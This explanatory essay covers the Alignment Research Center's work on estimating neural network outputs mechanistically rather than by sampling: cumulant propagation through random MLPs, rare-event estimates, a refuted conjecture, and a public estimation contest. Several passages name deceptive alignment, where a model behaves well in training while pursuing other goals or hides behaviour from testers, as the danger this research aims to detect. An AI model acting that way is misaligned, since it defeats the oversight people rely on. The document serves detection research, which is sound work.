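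The Alignment Research Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided the estimator is given a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation is meant for an algorithm and people need not understand it, which separates the programme from most interpretability research. The conjecture isn't fully mathematical, because the centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

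### From one neuron to a network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) worked out a simple case, that of a random multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

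For one neuron the calculation is short. If the neuron's incoming sum z is a standard Gaussian number, the average output after ReLU is

∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

The average squared output is ½, so the variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. Estimating the mean output to within roughly 0.01 by sampling would therefore take about 3,400 random inputs.

Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. The mean of its sum is the weighted sum of their means. Its variance also depends on how the outputs vary together, so the algorithm keeps a table of covariances Σ, which a layer with weights W turns into WΣWᵀ. ReLU changes the covariances again. If two standard Gaussian sums have a covariance of 0.1, their covariance after ReLU is about

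0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025

where ½ is ReLU's average slope. The exact value is 0.0258. In a wide random network the covariances between different neurons are small, so this shortcut works well. Applied to a single neuron's variance it would give 0.25 instead of 0.34, and that error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately. When they left out this step and a related correction for higher orders, the method could no longer compete with sampling.

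Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, but the output of ReLU is not Gaussian. Cumulants measure the difference. The first cumulant κ(X) is the mean, and the second, κ(X, Y), is the covariance, or the variance if X and Y are the same. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all ways of sorting its factors into groups, with one cumulant for each group. For two factors this gives

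average of XY = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

and the same rule for three factors defines the third cumulant, and so on. The third cumulant of a single variable X with mean m is the average of (X − m)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second are zero.

The ReLU output in the example has a third cumulant of about 0.33. A neuron in the next layer adds many such outputs with positive and negative weights, so most of the lopsidedness cancels. With 256 independent outputs and the usual initial weights, the sum's third cumulant would typically have a magnitude of about 0.014. Higher-order cumulants matter less and less in a wide random network, so the algorithm can ignore those above some order K. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, updates them at every layer, and returns the mean at the last layer.

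| Highest order K | Cumulants of that order at width 256 | Squared error shrinks with width n as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1/n² |
| 3 | 17 million | 1/n³ |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

Many of these numbers are duplicates, since the order of the neurons doesn't matter, and the third and higher orders can be stored more compactly. To reach a squared error of about 1/n³, sampling needs about n³ runs at n² operations each, or n⁵ operations. The third-order algorithm needs about n⁴, or n³ with compact storage. Its advantage is smaller for error targets between two orders, because the algorithm has to go up to the next order. Wu and colleagues proved that the algorithm is still faster than sampling by a factor of n for squared errors of about 1/n² or less. The proof requires a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU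 networks comes from experiments.

### Accuracy, rare events and depth

The experiments used networks with widths up to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually 10- to 100-fold. With eight, the algorithm was less efficient than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

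These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm did worse when measured by running time, often performing worse than sampling, because its code is not optimized. Unoptimized code is reasonable in a first test of an idea, but a developer who wanted to use the method would care about running time.

For safety, the results on rare events matter more. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became a small probability. The third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than answering zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000, and it remained the best method tested until they were nearly 10,000 times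 smaller than 1 in 5,700. Below that, no method did much better than answering zero. Estimating the third cumulants from samples and then calculating the tail from them was less accurate, so the algorithm's advantage didn't come only from the formula for the last step.

This is good evidence that a calculation can find events too rare to show up in samples. But the rare event was a large value in a random network, and nothing had made it hard to find. A catastrophe in a trained model might instead depend on a chain of learned steps.

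The main limit for random networks is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most about

c(L/n)ᴷ

for L hidden layers, where c depends only on K, and their measurements roughly agree. L/n is the depth-to-width ratio, which also controls the corrections in Roberts and Yaida's book. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth, so a deep enough network of any given width defeats the algorithm.

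They also used the estimates to train a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, by gradient descent on the calculated loss, with no sampled inputs. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than one trained on sampled inputs. This may be because sampling errors change from step to step and partly cancel, whereas errors in the calculation can push training in the same wrong direction every time.

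### What ARC took from the companies' theorists

Wu and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' Gaussian process paper, Jacot and colleagues' kernel, and Roberts and Yaida's book, but explain that this literature mostly addresses a different question. It averages over random weights for a fixed input, while ARC averages over random inputs for fixed weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the output weights are positive as often as negative, so the average output over all networks is zero. The theory can also be used to calculate that a typical network's average over inputs is about 0.8 above or below zero. Determining whether a particular network's average is 0.8 or −0.3 requires using its weights.

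Michael Winer, one of the paper's first authors, who comments on LessWrong as Mikewins, has described the debt in similar terms, calling knowledge of the Gaussian limit a "powerful intuition pump". Winer includes a slide about the two kinds of average in every talk on the subject, but listeners still recommend Roberts and Yaida's book by the end. Winer thinks the book is lovely but "not relevant to calculating averages for a specific value of theta", where theta is the weights.

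The algorithm has other precursors. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022. Formulas for passing a mean and variance through ReLU go back at least to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999. Wu and colleagues name a 2024 paper on covariances by Wright, Nakahira and Moura as their most direct precursor. They organize the higher cumulants with diagrams that come from statistical physics, as Dyer and Gur-Ari's do, but they don't cite Dyer and Gur-Ari.

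The most concrete borrowing from Google Brain is the critical initialization that Wu and colleagues used in their tanh experiments, citing the papers by Poole, Schoenholz and Pennington and their colleagues. They took the exact values, a weight variance of 2.025 and a bias variance of 0.111, from one of the networks in the work on dynamical isometry, although the algorithm doesn't depend on criticality.

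ARC's staff also reason in terms of signal propagation. In an earlier comment, Winer (posting as Mikewins) gave an informal argument, not a proof, that matching sampling should be possible in deep random networks. When gradients explode, tiny regions of input space give unrelated outputs, so the average is close to zero and zero is a good estimate. When gradients vanish, the signals in later layers hardly vary, so a straight-line approximation is enough. At criticality, gradients in a finite network still vanish, but more slowly, and a rough calculation suggested that this is just fast enough.

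Winer came to ARC from theoretical physics. After the release of ChatGPT, Winer, then a graduate student, tried to steer physics research towards alignment. Winer later judged that none of that work had direct value, although the machine learning theory learned along the way "comes in handy". None of the Google or Facebook theorists is an author of the 2026 paper or appears in its acknowledgements. Wu and colleagues did thank Geoffrey Irving, whom Sohl-Dickstein had thanked three years earlier for comments on the hot mess essay. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund the work.

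### The step to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a way to update the estimate after each training step would extend it to trained networks. ARC hopes that such estimates could reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, even if no training input exposes it.

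The present algorithm can't do this, because training can make a few high-order cumulants large. For example, a neuron might learn to output the product of ten signals, each randomly +1 or −1. Any ten of the eleven variables (the signals and the output) are independent, so the relationship is detectable only from all eleven together. An algorithm that stops at the fourth order would treat the neuron as unrelated to its inputs. To handle such cases, the estimator would need "advice" about which high-order terms to track.

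Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why the advice should come from watching training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a model's weights could hide something in this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, but an observer who recorded each structure as it formed might still understand it. This is a good reason to monitor training, but it doesn't show how to turn the record into advice. Winer admits that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

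Even very small trained networks are hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) released a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and it failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. ARC's standard for understanding is much stricter than that of most interpretability research, but the gap between these models and ones with billions of parameters is still enormous.

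A more ambitious version of the theory failed in December 2026. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with the number of samples N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, without limit. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the sum of its own squared errors finite, which would make it better than sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor. If the conjecture had held, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with this purely mathematical advantage, without first defining "mechanistic".

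In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample very probably refutes the general conjecture, although the better performance does occur in several particular problems. They regard the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which it does not contradict, but a larger one for the hope of replacing the principle with something simple and formal. They had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and called this a strategic mistake because AI systems were likely to be able to settle such a problem soon.

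### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already invited others to improve the algorithm. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) introduced a contest, run with the company AIcrowd, that started with a warm-up round. Each entry was a program that received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate their average outputs. Contestants could use white-box methods, which use a network's weights, or black-box methods, which only observe what the network does. ARC encouraged them to work with language models. According to AIcrowd, the ranking depended on squared error and the number of arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gave no advantage.

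| Round | Width | Layers | Depth-to-width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.03 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant-based methods a better chance. This cut the depth-to-width ratio by a factor of eight, which makes the squared error of the second-order algorithm 64 times smaller if the conjectured formula holds.

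The compute budget was a further difficulty. In both phases, it was enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs. By Wu and colleagues' own operation counts, their third-order algorithm would have exceeded the budget in both phases, by a factor of about four in Phase 2. Their second-order algorithm would have used only about 5% of the Phase 2 budget.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of a Phase 2 entry from August, describes a method that takes a weighted average of two estimates, 75% from a form of covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. Averaging helps because the two estimates have different errors. On 100 public test networks, the method's error was about 25% lower than the baseline's.

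Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 another $100,000. Some of the money was for the best algorithmic contribution, judged on an entry's ideas as well as its score. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC was most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in ones that rely heavily on sampling or on finely tuned constants. This fits ARC's aims, since a better way to sample random networks would not help much with a model that hides its behaviour from testers. But the Phase 1 results show that, outside the wide and shallow case, ARC's approach had not yet beaten the ordinary one on its own test problem.

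### The dispute over what the theory is worth

In their 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning could give interpretability and safety firmer foundations. This is a broader case for theory than ARC's, which concerns a single algorithm. It is most plausible for interpretability, because a theory of how representations form might help researchers decide which parts of a network to explain. Imbue, where Simon partly works, wants the theory as a way to democratize AI, so its support is little evidence of whether safety teams want it.

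A reviewer on LessWrong had a low opinion of the field, largely because of the papers on infinite width. The reviewer partly changed position within three days, but still considered μP unlikely to matter for safety. That seems right for μP's main use, choosing training settings.

μP could still matter in another way. Winer, as Mikewins, pointed out that real trained networks don't have the jointly Gaussian signals of the infinite-width limit, and wanted ARC to face this problem as soon as possible. One of the test cases Winer mentioned was a wide network trained under mean-field or μP scaling, where the simplification no longer holds. Such a network learns features and is still within reach of theory, so it might be a useful step between random networks and real ones.

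Other critics object that these results ignore the structure of data. ARC's algorithm is especially open to this objection because its inputs are pure Gaussian noise, unlike those of any language model. One reply is that the theory can take data into account, since Cagnetta and colleagues predicted scaling exponents from statistics of text. But their prediction concerned the average loss, and safety researchers need to know about particular behaviours.

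Winer replies that a model and its data call for different kinds of caution. Training has optimized the model to look good to people, perhaps even to fool them, but nothing has optimized the natural world to do so. It is therefore safe to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. For example, if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output for that distribution. The squared error still falls only as 1/T, where T is the number of samples, but it is smaller than the error from running every sample through the model.

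This works for inputs that nobody has chosen with the model in mind. It is less convincing for a public chatbot, because some users write prompts to make it misbehave, and past samples may not include future attacks. According to Winer, Alignment Research Center has spent very little time on realistic data and has done little recent work on what counts as good behaviour. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, and Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.
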